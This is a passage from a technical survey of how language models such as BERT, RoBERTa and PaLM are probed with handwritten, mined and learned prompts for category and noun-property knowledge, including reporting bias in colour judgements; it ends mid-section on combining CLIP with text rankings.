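The article before the blank ("a" or "an") may have affected a well-known test of categories. In *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues (2020) tested BERT on hypernyms, the names of broader categories, such as "bird" for a robin. There were nine possible answers: bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable. In the prompt "A bumblebee is an [MASK]", the word "an" is enough to identify the answer, because "insect" is the only category that begins with a vowel. BERT predicted "insect" for bumblebees and bedbugs in the singular. In the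 plural, which has no article, it predicted "birds" for bumblebees and "fish" for bedbugs.

### Asking for the category

That study mainly tested whether BERT could answer the same question in the singular and in the plural. In an earlier test by Ettinger, BERT chose the right category for all 18 nouns in the singular. Ravichander and colleagues extended the list to 576 nouns and compared BERT with word2vec, an older set of word vectors. For word2vec, the answer was the category whose vector was closest to the noun's.

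| | Singular correct | Plural correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.5% | 44.1% | 36.6% |
| word2vec | 60.6% | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| BERT given only the noun and a gap | 30.6% | 39.8% | 20.7% |

When BERT gave the correct answer for a singular noun, it also got the plural right barely more than half the time. It got both right for 36.6% of the nouns. That is a weak sign of consistency, because it would get both right for about 30% if the singular and plural results were unrelated. Even for a common noun like "car", BERT completed "a car is a" with "vehicle" but "cars are" with "trees".

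The last row comes from prompts like "robin [MASK]", which don't express any relation. Adding "is a" more than doubles BERT's accuracy in the singular, while adding "are" in the plural raises it by only four points. The article clue can explain some of the difference between singular and plural, but insects make up at most 23% of the nouns, and BERT also failed on other categories. Familiarity with the sentence pattern is another likely cause. When Wikipedia contained the noun and its category in the pattern "[noun] is a [category]", BERT was right 78.3% of the time. Definitions usually take this form, which could be why the singular works better for categories even though the plural works better for adjectives.

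Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, objected that such simple prompts might hide knowledge that BERT has. They tried a wider range of prompts on 863 nouns from 25 categories, with BERT-base choosing from its whole vocabulary. BERT often repeated the noun, as in "a yacht is a yacht", so they also scored the answers with the noun removed from the ranking.

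| Prompt | First answer correct | With the noun removed |
|---|---|---|
| a NOUN is a type of [MASK] | 16.2% | 31.4% |
| a NOUN is a [MASK] | 30.3% | 38.7% |
| my favorite [MASK] is a NOUN | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| a [MASK], such as a NOUN | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| a NOUN is a [MASK]. So is a SECOND NOUN (a similar word) | 41.2% | 47.2% |
| the same, with a second noun from the right category | 51.7% | 57.4% |

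The prompt wording "a type of" expresses the relation most explicitly but gives the worst results. Hanna and Mareček think the phrase is rarer in BERT's training text than plain "is a". For the colour mauve, BERT completed the prompt with "wine", "coffee" and "grape". "Such as" works better, perhaps because writers often use it to introduce examples of a category. Adding a second noun to the prompt helps most, and it can also clarify which meaning is intended, since "orange" paired with "purple" must be a colour. But getting the best result requires choosing the second noun from the right category, which means already knowing the answer. When the program used word vectors to pick a similar word instead, accuracy fell by ten points.

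They also averaged the predictions from "is a", "is an" and "is a type of" to work around the effect of the article. BERT then produced more answers like "animal" and "instrument". Accuracy didn't improve when only the listed category counted as correct, but when any broader category in WordNet also counted, it rose from 46.6% to 53.0% with the noun removed.

The ranking of the templates also depends on the reference answers. Hanna and Mareček checked by hand 100 answers to the "such as" prompt that had been marked wrong and found that 35 were right, such as BERT's answer that embezzlement is a "felony". This suggests a true accuracy of about 66%. The same check on the "favorite" prompt suggests 76%, which would put it ahead of "such as". Some templates produce more correct answers that are missing from the reference list, so scoring against that list underestimates their accuracy more.

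A prompt can also be accurate while giving uninformative answers. On a harder set of 1,500 words, "my favorite [MASK] is" gave "word" as the first answer for 305 of them, which is true of every word and so doesn't distinguish between them. With "such as", "few" was among the top 15 answers for 438 words, probably because of phrases like "a few, such as Minneapolis". The template "a type of" was the least accurate in the table, but its most common first answer appeared for only 37 words. Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, also found that the statistical and linguistic properties of prompts affect how well they recover categories.

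### Finding better wordings in text

A program can collect wordings from text, which avoids relying on a researcher's intuition. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, did this for LAMA's 41 Wikidata relations. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that contained both the subject and the object of a known fact, then turned the words between them into a prompt. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "x was born in y". For sentences like "the capital of France is Paris", where important words come before the subject, they used a grammatical analysis to decide which words to keep. They also made paraphrases by translating prompts into German and back. They kept up to 40 candidates from each method and chose among them using separate facts, about 950 per relation.

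Replacing the original handwritten prompts, while still using one prompt per relation, raised BERT-large's accuracy from 32.3% to 39.4%. Some one-word edits had large effects. Changing "in" to "at" in "x plays in y position" raised accuracy by 23 points, and changing "was" to "is" in "x was created in y" raised it by 10 points.

These gains are smaller when common answers don't dominate the score. Jiang and colleagues also computed accuracy separately for each correct answer and averaged the results. In one relation, French is the native language of more than half the people, but in this average it counts no more than any other language. On this measure, BERT-large improved only from 25.7% to 28.1%. BERT-base's best single prompts raised ordinary accuracy by three points but didn't improve this average. Better prompts therefore work partly by steering the model towards common answers, which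 fits the guided guessing that Cao and colleagues found.

The method would need changes to work for noun properties. A search for sentences with both "strawberries" and "red" would mostly find "red strawberries" rather than "strawberries are red". The resulting prompt, "[MASK] strawberries", would favour adjectives that distinguish some strawberries from others, such as "fresh" or "frozen". Jiang and colleagues also had a separate prompt for each relation, whereas "most NOUNS are" has to cover colour, size, taste and all other properties. Separate templates for colour and taste might help more than another paraphrase of "are". A program can also search for wordings that need not be natural English, but these learned prompts have other problems.

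### A bad question or missing knowledge?

Like Petroni and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues treat the score from one prompt as a lower bound on what the model knows, since the model may have learned the fact from a sentence worded very differently. RoBERTa-large's sharp drop in score on the prompt "a bear has" supports this view.

Trying more prompts creates more chances to be right by luck. One random ranking of the 209 McRae adjectives has a 4.8% chance of putting a given answer in the top ten. With eleven independent random rankings, the chance that at least one does is 42%. Real templates aren't independent, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still inflate the score. Jiang and colleagues report that at least one of their prompts gave the right answer for 56.1% of facts with BERT-large, and they treat this as a ceiling for methods that combine prompts, not as a measure of knowledge.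 Scoring each object's colour with whichever template suits it best can inflate the score in the same way.

Ravichander and colleagues distinguish two reasons for probing a model. Someone who wants a list of properties for a search engine needs only one template that works, while someone who wants to show that BERT has a general grasp of categories needs it to succeed in both the singular and the plural. They add that a well-chosen template can make the model seem to understand a relation when it is only matching a familiar pattern.

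It is reasonable to expect a model to answer consistently only when the prompts mean the same thing. "All apples are red" is false and "some apples are red" is true, so a model that gave different adjectives after "all" and "some" might be right. "Usually" and "generally" are closer in meaning, so comparing them is fairer. ParaRel, a 2021 test by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, checks whether a model gives the same answer to paraphrases of a question about a factual relation. BERT and similar models often gave different answers. They also tend to give the same answer after changes that should matter, such as an added "not".

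Larger models have a related problem. In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) tested six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One method uses the probability of the model's answer, and another prompts the model to judge whether its answer was right. They varied the prompts by adding typos or extra spaces, shuffling the answer options, or putting a worked example before the question.

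To measure consistency, they compared the questions that a method counted as known before and after the change. If these sets are $A_1$ and $A_2$, their overlap is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|}$$

They also measured the overlap for the questions counted as unknown, and combined the two overlaps with a harmonic mean, which is low if either overlap is low. A value of 1 means that no question switched between known and unknown. On exam questions, shuffling the options gave values from 0.27 to 0.79 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and with some methods the 70-billion-parameter model was less consistent than the ones with 1 or 3 billion.

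Zhao and colleagues blame only the methods, but their results suggest that the models are also at fault. After the answer options were shuffled, the model OLMo-2 gave the same answer to at most 26% of the questions that a method had counted as known both times, about what random choice among four options would produce. Cloze prompts have no options to shuffle, so these figures don't apply to BERT.

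Another of their findings does apply to noun properties. When the Mistral model judged its own answers, the usual score for detecting gaps in its knowledge stayed at 0.50 after the small changes to the prompts, but the overlap after shuffling was only 0.46, so the results for individual questions had changed. Similarly, two templates could each succeed on 287 of the 509 McRae nouns, but on a different set of 287.

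If a model gives correct properties for a noun with only some templates, its failures with the others are more likely due to the wording than to missing knowledge. Missing knowledge becomes the more likely explanation when the model fails with every reasonable template and people who check its answers by hand also reject them.

### Choosing, reporting and combining templates

Besides setting nouns aside for choosing a template, researchers should fix the selection rule before looking at the results. By the rough calculation above, a margin of two points on recall requires almost 300 nouns, which is more than most studies can spare. Researchers can instead split the nouns into five groups, choose the template on four and score the fifth, then repeat until every group has been scored. Each noun is then scored with a template chosen without it.

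Each model needs its own template, because the choice of a shared one can determine how the models compare. With "all NOUNS are", GPT-2's recall is more than twice RoBERTa-large's, but with "a NOUN is generally" the two are almost level. Printing the results for every template, as Yang and colleagues do, is still useful because it shows the spread. Reporting how many nouns succeed with all, some or none of the templates would add information that is lost in averages.

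Combining several templates makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The simplest method in Jiang and colleagues averages the log-probabilities. For an adjective $a$, a noun $n$ and $K$ templates $t_1, \dots, t_K$, the score is

$$s(a \mid n) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log P(a \mid t_i(n))$$

where $t_i(n)$ is the template with the noun filled in. Taking logarithms first penalizes a word that is very unlikely in any of the templates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "round" has a probability of 5% after "balloons can be" and 4% after "most balloons are", while "inflated" has 10% and 0.01%. Averaging the plain probabilities puts "inflated" slightly ahead, at 5.0% against 4.5%. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to comparing 4.5% for "round" with 0.3% for "inflated", so the word that suits both templates wins easily.

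Averaging over more templates can raise or lower accuracy. For BERT-base, averaging the five best paraphrased prompts raised accuracy from 34.1% to 36.6%. For BERT-large, with mined and handwritten prompts together, accuracy rose from 39.4% with one prompt to 40.6% with three, then fell to 38.4% with five. Giving each prompt its own learned weight worked best, at 43.9%, but Jiang and colleagues had hundreds of training facts per relation for learning the weights. With only 50 development nouns, eleven weights could easily overfit those nouns, so an equal average of the few best templates is safer.

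## Prompts found by automatic search

Jiang and colleagues collected candidate wordings from text and kept the ones that worked best. A program can also build a prompt by adjusting it step by step until the model completes a set of training facts correctly. On LAMA, this raises scores more than mining or paraphrasing does. But the prompt may encode answers from the training facts, in which case the score no longer measures the information already in the model.

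### Searching for words

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) replaces the wording between the subject and the gap with a fixed number of "trigger" tokens, which are the same for every fact in a relation. The triggers all start as mask symbols. The program then improves them using up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of which are in LAMA's test set.

At each step, the program picks one trigger position and computes the gradient there, a vector that indicates how to change the input at that position to make the correct answers more probable. It then looks for vocabulary entries whose own vectors point in that direction:

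$$\text{candidates} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k}\; \left[\, e_w \cdot \nabla \log P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{prompt}) \,\right]$$

Here $e_w$ is the input vector of entry $w$, and the gradient is taken at the chosen position. The formula only estimates the effect of a swap, so the program tries each of the $k$ candidates on a second batch of facts and keeps the best. At the end, it returns the prompt that did best on separate development facts.

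AutoPrompt's prompts are rarely grammatical English. Its prompt for finding what Hall Overton played, for example, was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto [MASK]". With prompts like this, BERT-base reached 43.3% precision on LAMA, compared with 31.1% with the handwritten prompts and 34.1% with the best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues.

### Searching for vectors

The network receives vectors, not words, so a prompt doesn't have to consist of vocabulary entries at all. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt, which searches for the vectors directly. The handwritten prompt "[X] is [MASK] citizen", for example, becomes

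$$[X]\;\; v_1\;\; [\text{MASK}]\;\; v_2$$

where $v_1$ starts as BERT's vector for "is" and $v_2$ as its vector for "citizen". Training then changes these two vectors and leaves the rest of the model alone. For a relation with $n$ training facts, where fact $i$ has the subject $s_i$ and the object $o_i$, it minimizes

$$L(v_1, v_2) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(o_i \mid s_i, v_1, v_2)$$

The loss falls as the correct objects become more probable.

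OptiPrompt raised BERT-base's score to 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt in the same test. On one-to-one relations such as "capital of", however, OptiPrompt scored 59.6%, lower than the handwritten prompts' 68.0%. The gains came from relations in which many subjects share an answer.

Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, developed a similar method and called the results soft prompts. One of their examples is "performed until his death in", which suits a male singer but not a female painter. Training can weaken "performed" and "his" without deleting them. They also combined several prompts per relation, with learned weights:

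$$P(y \mid x, r) = \sum_{t} P(t \mid r)\, P(y \mid t, x)$$

Most of the improvement came from the vectors. For BERT-large, learning only the weights raised precision from 39.4% to 40.0%, while learning only the vectors raised it to 50.7%. Prompts that started from random vectors worked nearly as well as those that started from mined sentences. Qin and Eisner concluded that earlier work had underestimated the factual knowledge in language models.

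### What the search learns from the training facts

Zhong and colleagues doubted their own gains because training facts can reveal which answers are common. A thousand people's birthplaces show this, even though knowing that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. A program that always gave the most common training answer for each relation got 17.3% of LAMA right. Another, which also used the words in the subject's name, got 24.6%. It learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

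To test whether prompts can pick up such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts on a BERT with random weights. This network was never trained on text, so every correct answer must come from the facts used to train the prompts. OptiPrompt reached 19.9%, compared with 50.8% on the real BERT-base. Nearly all the correct answers on the random network were the most common answer for their relation. The real model may also have learned some of the facts that prompt training alone can get right, so subtracting 19.9% from 50.8% may not give an accurate measure of what it learned.

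AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but its search is harder and may need a trained network to exploit the patterns. With the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. On the positions of sports players, the handwritten prompt scored 0.5% and AutoPrompt's scored 41.7%, which is also the score for always answering "midfielder". Shin and colleagues had banned proper nouns and known answers from the triggers to prevent prompts from scoring well this way, but the search still found "explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK]", which produced "bishop" for every person in the test.

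A very small edit can have a similar effect. When Jiang and colleagues' method changed "has the position of [MASK]" to "has the position of a [MASK]", the proportion of BERT's answers that were "bishop" rose from 9.5% to 50.9%. "Bishop" was the correct answer in 27.3% of cases.

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three programs could predict it from the training facts alone: the one that used words in names, a BERT trained from random weights, or a BERT trained from random input vectors. The table gives BERT-base's precision in percent.

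| Facts | Handwritten | Mined and paraphrased | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats handwritten prompts by 27 points on easy facts but by only 2 on hard ones. OptiPrompt gains almost 9 points on the hard facts, which is the best evidence that a learned prompt can recover knowledge that an ordinary sentence misses. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a prompt might find patterns that all three programs overlooked.

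### Answers that come from the template

Cao and colleagues tested AutoPrompt's prompts alongside mined and handwritten ones when they compared BERT's answers with and without the subject, the comparison that led them to speak of "guided guessing". The two sets of answers were strongly correlated for all three types of prompt. They also measured how far the distribution of answers without a subject was from that of the correct answers in LAMA, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 12.3 for handwritten prompts, 10.4 for mined ones and 10.3 for AutoPrompt's. BERT-large's precision was higher where the divergence was lower, at 30.4%, 39.5% and 40.4% respectively.

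Some of the better prompts clearly don't express the relation being tested. For the place where someone worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, while "x used to work in y" scored only 11.0%. For the category of a thing, changing "x is a y" to "x is a small y" raised precision from 30.2% to 52.6%. Cao and colleagues conclude that better prompts fit the answer distribution instead of retrieving more knowledge.

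This is a little too sweeping, because a new prompt can also bring the predictions closer to the correct answers by making the right kind of word fit the blank. The handwritten prompt "x is y citizen" scored zero. "Norwegian" fits it better than "Norway", which is the answer scored as correct, and in one of Zhong and colleagues' examples BERT did predict "Danish". Replacing that prompt corrects bad wording, and the divergence can't be used to distinguish such a correction from overfitting.

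Later work mostly supports the objection. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that learned prompts favour certain answers, whether the prompts consist of words or vectors. Its training method reduced the bias and improved accuracy. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) corrects the model's answers using its internal response to the prompt without a subject. After the correction, the best searched prompts and handwritten ones performed about equally well. This suggests that any real gain from searching is smaller than Zhong and colleagues' results on hard facts imply.

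### Three sources of bias

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, traced the problem to its causes by diagramming everything that influences a probe's score. They found three "backdoor paths", which connect the model to its score through something other than its ability.

A model's score depends partly on how well the prompt fits the model's training text. On prompts asking which languages a person speaks, BERT-large scored between 3.9% and 65.4% depending on the wording, even though the prompts meant the same thing. The name used for the subject can also change the answer. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". Overlap between the training text and the test can also affect scores. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, the source of LAMA's facts, and GPT-2 wasn't. After both were trained further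 on the Wikipedia passages behind LAMA, BERT-large's lead over GPT-2 medium fell from 16.5 points to 9.4.

They propose one remedy for all three, which is to average over many prompts $p$ and many ways $x$ of naming the test items:

$$P(E \mid do(M = m), R = r) = \sum_{p}\sum_{x} P(p, x)\, P(E \mid m, r, p, x)$$

$E$ is the score, $M$ the model and $R$ the relation. The "do" means the researcher sets the model and cuts its links to the other causes. In practice, Cao and colleagues sampled prompts and names and weighted them equally. They ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of relations. With a random prompt and name each time, only 5.5% of the rankings matched the most common one. Averaging over the sampled prompts and names raised this to 68.5%.

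Stable rankings can still be wrong, because averaging keeps any bias that all the prompts share. Cao and colleagues also excluded many-to-many relations, which are the most similar to noun properties. They left learned prompts out of their diagram because training adds further unknown links. Still, the sources of bias they describe apply to nouns. A noun can be singular or plural, or have a synonym such as "couch" for "sofa", and RoBERTa was trained on much more text than BERT.

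### Prompts that fit only one model

A prompt that states a question clearly should work for any model that processes English. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested whether prompts found by searching with one model also work on others. The table gives precision in percent on a shared set of LAMA facts.

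| Model tested | Handwritten | AutoPrompt, searched on BERT-base | AutoPrompt, searched on the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.8 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 37.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.7 | 14.4 | 18.6 |

Prompts found using BERT-base keep most of their advantage on BERT-large, about half of it on RoBERTa-large, and almost none on GPT-2. Prompts found using GPT-2 medium gave BERT-base a score of only 18.0%, about half its score with handwritten prompts. Comparing models with one set of searched prompts therefore favours the model used to find them.

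Learned vectors transfer much worse, because each model arranges its vectors differently. RoBERTa-base scored 2.3% with OptiPrompt vectors trained on BERT-base, against 46.2% with vectors trained on RoBERTa-base itself. Replacing the vectors with the nearest vocabulary entries doesn't help, since it reduced BERT-base's own score from 48.3% to 1.2%. Those words therefore explain little about how a soft prompt works, and *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) still treats interpreting soft prompts as an open problem.

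Using two models in the search raised average precision over 15 models from 26.9% to 29.5% when BERT-base proposed the triggers and T5-large, a model that generates text, chose among them. Other pairs of models did worse. A prompt that transfers between models may still contain hints to the answers, since "consecrated" probably makes any model trained on English more likely to predict "bishop".

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoded and known facts. A fact is encoded if the model can complete it in some suitable context, and known only if the model can recall it whatever the phrasing or direction of the question. A single prompt found by search can support only the claim that a fact is encoded, and only if the prompt doesn't supply the answer.

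### Learned prompts for noun properties

No published study appears to have trained prompts on feature norms. The closest is Qin and Eisner's test on LAMA's 16 ConceptNet relations, which include HasProperty. Their learned prompts raised BERT-large's average precision from 0.1% to 14.5%, but this gain is less impressive than it looks. The starting point was so low because they had discarded prompts written for single facts, many of which revealed the answer. With those prompts, BERT-large had scored 19.2% in the original LAMA test.

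A prompt trained on feature norms could easily learn the answers from them. A prompt that ignored the noun completely would minimize its training loss by giving each adjective a probability equal to its share of the noun-adjective pairs. "Small" is correct for 120 of the 509 McRae nouns and makes up 7.5% of the pairs. If no adjective is more common, the prompt would rank "small" first for every noun, and 24% of its first answers would be correct. BERT-large got only 17% with "most NOUNS are [MASK]" on the nouns checked by hand, so a prompt that had learned a single word would appear to have uncovered hidden knowledge.

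The norms are also small. A prompt of five vectors for BERT-large has 5,120 adjustable numbers, more than three for every pair in the McRae set. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) provides a larger collection, with the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of over 5,000 things. It could be used to train a separate prompt for each kind of property, with the norms kept for testing.

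Both the nouns and the adjectives need to be split into training and test sets. If only the nouns are split, "small" will be a correct answer in both sets. Qin and Eisner did the equivalent for LAMA by making sure that no answer appeared in both training and test facts. For BERT-large, this cut the gain from soft prompts by about three quarters, from about 12 points to 3.2. They reasonably take the remaining gain as evidence that the prompts generalize.

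For the McRae set, a researcher could divide the nouns and the adjectives into five groups each, train on four groups of each, and test on pairs whose noun and adjective both come from the remaining groups. If the pairs were spread evenly, each round would have about 1,020 pairs for training and 64 for testing, and 25 rounds would test every pair once. Close synonyms such as "big" and "large" should go in the same group, since a prompt that favours one will probably favour the other. The model should rank only the held-out adjectives, because training will have pushed the training adjectives to the top. With about 42 candidates, a random ranking would put a correct adjective in the top ten 24% of the time, so a fair comparison requires scoring the handwritten template on the same short list.

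Two further controls show where a learned prompt's score comes from. The first masks the noun, ranks the adjectives once, and scores that ranking against every noun's reference answers. The resulting score requires no knowledge of any noun. The second repeats the whole search on a BERT with random weights, using the same training pairs and several random starts. Continuous prompts are better for this control because AutoPrompt's score of zero on LAMA was uninformative. If the learned prompt beats the handwritten one on new adjectives and clearly beats both controls, the improvement probably reflects something BERT had already learned about the nouns.

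## Why obvious properties are hard to extract

No prompt can extract a property that a model never learned, and text is a poor place to learn that bananas are yellow. In Google Books, "green banana" occurs more than four times as often as "yellow banana", as Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus*. When Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked RoBERTa-large for the usual colour of bananas, it ranked "green" first. (Both titles allude to a thought experiment about an octopus that learns language without any experience of life on land.)

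### Reporting bias

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed a maxim of quantity: people in conversation give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Most listeners learn nothing new from "yellow banana", but they learn from "green banana" that the banana isn't ripe.

Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, applied the maxim to programs that collect general knowledge from text. Such programs tend to treat frequent statements as more likely to be true. Gordon and Van Durme counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text and showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. Phrases like "my head" and "her head" occur 18.9 million times, while the same phrases with "gallbladder" occur 17,419 times, although nearly everyone has both.

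Obviousness is only one cause of the mismatch between text and reality. People also write about what interests them. Texts mention plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, even though motorcycles crash about 650 times as often per mile. People do write down some ordinary facts. For example, "brown hair" appears more often than "red hair", though red hair is still mentioned far more than its share of the population would suggest.

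Text also contains indirect evidence of obvious facts. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" is worth writing only if trees usually have them. Gordon and Van Durme recommended looking for sentences like these. A count of neighbouring words misses such evidence, but a neural network trained on whole passages might pick some of it up.

In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) compared models' probabilities for actions, from blinking to being murdered, with US statistics on how often these happen to a person. The models diverged more from the statistics than plain word counts did, with Kullback–Leibler divergences of 3.77 for BERT-large and 3.08 for RoBERTa-large, against 2.94 for the counts. BERT-large's most probable completion of "The person is [MASK]" was "killed". Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT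 overestimates how often people die because Wikipedia has so many biographies of dead people. The prompt also contributes, since few people would complete it with "breathing", even though everyone breathes.

They also tested colours, using Wikipedia sentences in which a colour describes a noun and hiding the colour. BERT-large restored it in 56.4% of cases, and in 70.1% after further training on over a million such sentences. But the "correct" colour was whichever one the writer had used, and for bananas that was most often green. After the extra training, both BERT-large and RoBERTa-large ranked green first for a banana. The higher score therefore reflects a closer match to the text, including its bias, and measuring that bias requires reference answers from outside the text.

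### Comparing models with people's colour judgements

Paik and colleagues collected such answers in CoDa, the Color Dataset, which covers 521 common objects. Online workers rated how often each object appears in each of 11 colours, and the researchers turned the ratings into percentages. A lemon, for example, is 73% yellow. A clustering program then sorted the objects into three groups, according to whether they have one typical colour, several, or none.

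The table compares the answers of three families of text-only models (GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT) with two rankings of the colours. One ranking comes from people's ratings and the other from how often each colour word precedes the object's name in Google Books. A correlation of 1 means that the model puts the colours in the same order as the ranking.

| Typical colours | Objects | Example | Mentions with a colour word | Models' correlation with people | Models' correlation with text |
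|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 198 | carrot | 5.6% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Several | 208 | apple | 9.7% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Any | 115 | car | 20.3% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

The fourth column supports Grice's maxim well, since writers name a car's colour far more often than a carrot's. In all three groups, the models' answers agree more with the text than with people, even though Paik and colleagues tried about ten templates for each object and kept the one whose answer agreed best with people.

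They also conclude that models struggle most with objects of one colour, but the evidence for this is thin. The difference between 0.40 and 0.43 is about what chance would produce, given how much the correlations vary between objects. Rank correlation is also a poor measure for these objects. When 80% of the ratings for a carrot are orange, the order of the other ten colours is mostly noise, and a model gets a lower score for failing to reproduce it.

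The correlation with text may also be higher because "black" and "white" are common before many nouns, and the models in earlier sections favoured them whatever the noun. A model that ranked the colours in the same order for every noun would still correlate somewhat with the text. Comparing the tested model's answers for carrots with the word counts for another object would show how much of the 0.63 correlation depends on carrots.

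The banana is an extreme case. For 43.9% of the one-colour objects, the colour that most often precedes the noun in Google Books is correct. Reporting bias makes obvious colours rarer in text, but they often still appear more than other colours.

### Larger models

Paik and colleagues argued that training on text alone limits what a model can learn about colour. Their text-only models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters, including Google's PaLM. They used the same wording for every object, such as "It is known that most carrots have the color" followed by a gap, and ranked the 11 colours. In some runs, they put five solved examples before the prompt. In the table, accuracy is the percentage of objects for which the most typical colour ranked first. The correlations are for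 runs with five examples.

| | Parameters | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, five examples | Correlation with people | Correlation with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | – | 36.3 | – | 0.44 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 335 million | 37.6 | – | – | – |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 50.9 | 48.0 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3, smallest | 350 million | 17.9 | 20.5 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3, largest | 175 billion | 55.5 | 63.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
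| PaLM-8B | 8 billion | 29.6 | 43.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM-62B | 62 billion | 34.2 | 58.2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| PaLM-540B | 540 billion | 42.6 | 64.9 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

RoBERTa-large barely beats the word counts, while PaLM-540B with five examples gets almost two thirds of the objects right. The true gap is probably wider, because RoBERTa's score comes from Paik and colleagues, who evaluated each small model on whichever template worked best for each object. Liu and colleagues found that small models can drop to chance level under the stricter rules they applied to the large ones.

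The largest gains were on objects with one typical colour. With five examples, GPT-3 got 82.3% of these right and PaLM-540B 80.8%, compared with 43.9% for the word counts. Liu and colleagues analysed ten of PaLM's errors and found only one clear mistake (a red picnic basket). The rest involved ambiguous questions or problems with the dataset. The largest models also agree more with people than with the text, reversing the pattern in smaller ones. So the limit that Paik and colleagues inferred applies to small models, at least for colour.

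Liu and colleagues suggest two ways the large models may have learned the colours from text. The study's word counts cover only phrases of two or three words, so the models may have memorised colours from longer passages. The models may also have learned that "most" is used for the typical case, and that writers rarely put it before "green bananas".

Model size alone doesn't explain the two accuracy columns. PaLM-540B gained 22 points from five examples, which can't have taught it the colours of hundreds of other objects. Without examples, it scored lower than T5-XXL, which has a fiftieth of its parameters. Much of what looks like missing knowledge in a large model is therefore a failure to extract the answer, as with the templates for BERT.

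More recent models need fewer parameters to predict typical colours. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, asked Qwen2, a text model with 7 billion parameters, to rank CoDa's colours without examples. Its ranking correlated at 0.57 with people's, well above the 0.35 for PaLM-8B, also without examples. GPT-4 picked the more typical of two colours 94.6% of the time, where guessing would get half right. Traces of the bias remain, since both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated how many sheep are black, which Cui and colleagues blame on the idiom "black sheep".

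### Taking visible properties from pictures

If obvious properties are hard to extract because writers leave out what readers can see, pictures should supply them. Yang and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images, and training moves each caption's vector closer to the vector of its image. For each noun, the researchers took ten pictures from a web image search and measured how close each picture's vector was to the vector of a sentence such as "An object with the property of blue", using one sentence for each candidate adjective. They then ranked the adjectives by average closeness across the ten pictures.

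CLIP and RoBERTa-large make different mistakes. For the bluejay, RoBERTa-large's first five adjectives were "male", "black", "small", "healthy" and "white", while CLIP ranked "blue" first. For the raven, RoBERTa-large ranked "black" first, while CLIP ranked "unlucky" and "nocturnal" highest and did not have "black" in its first five.

Yang and colleagues combined the two rankings by trusting pictures more for concrete adjectives, those that name something the senses can perceive:

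$$\text{Rank}(a) = (1 - c_a) \cdot \text{Rank}_{\text{RoBERTa}}(a) + c_a \cdot \text{Rank}_{\text{CLIP}}(a)$$

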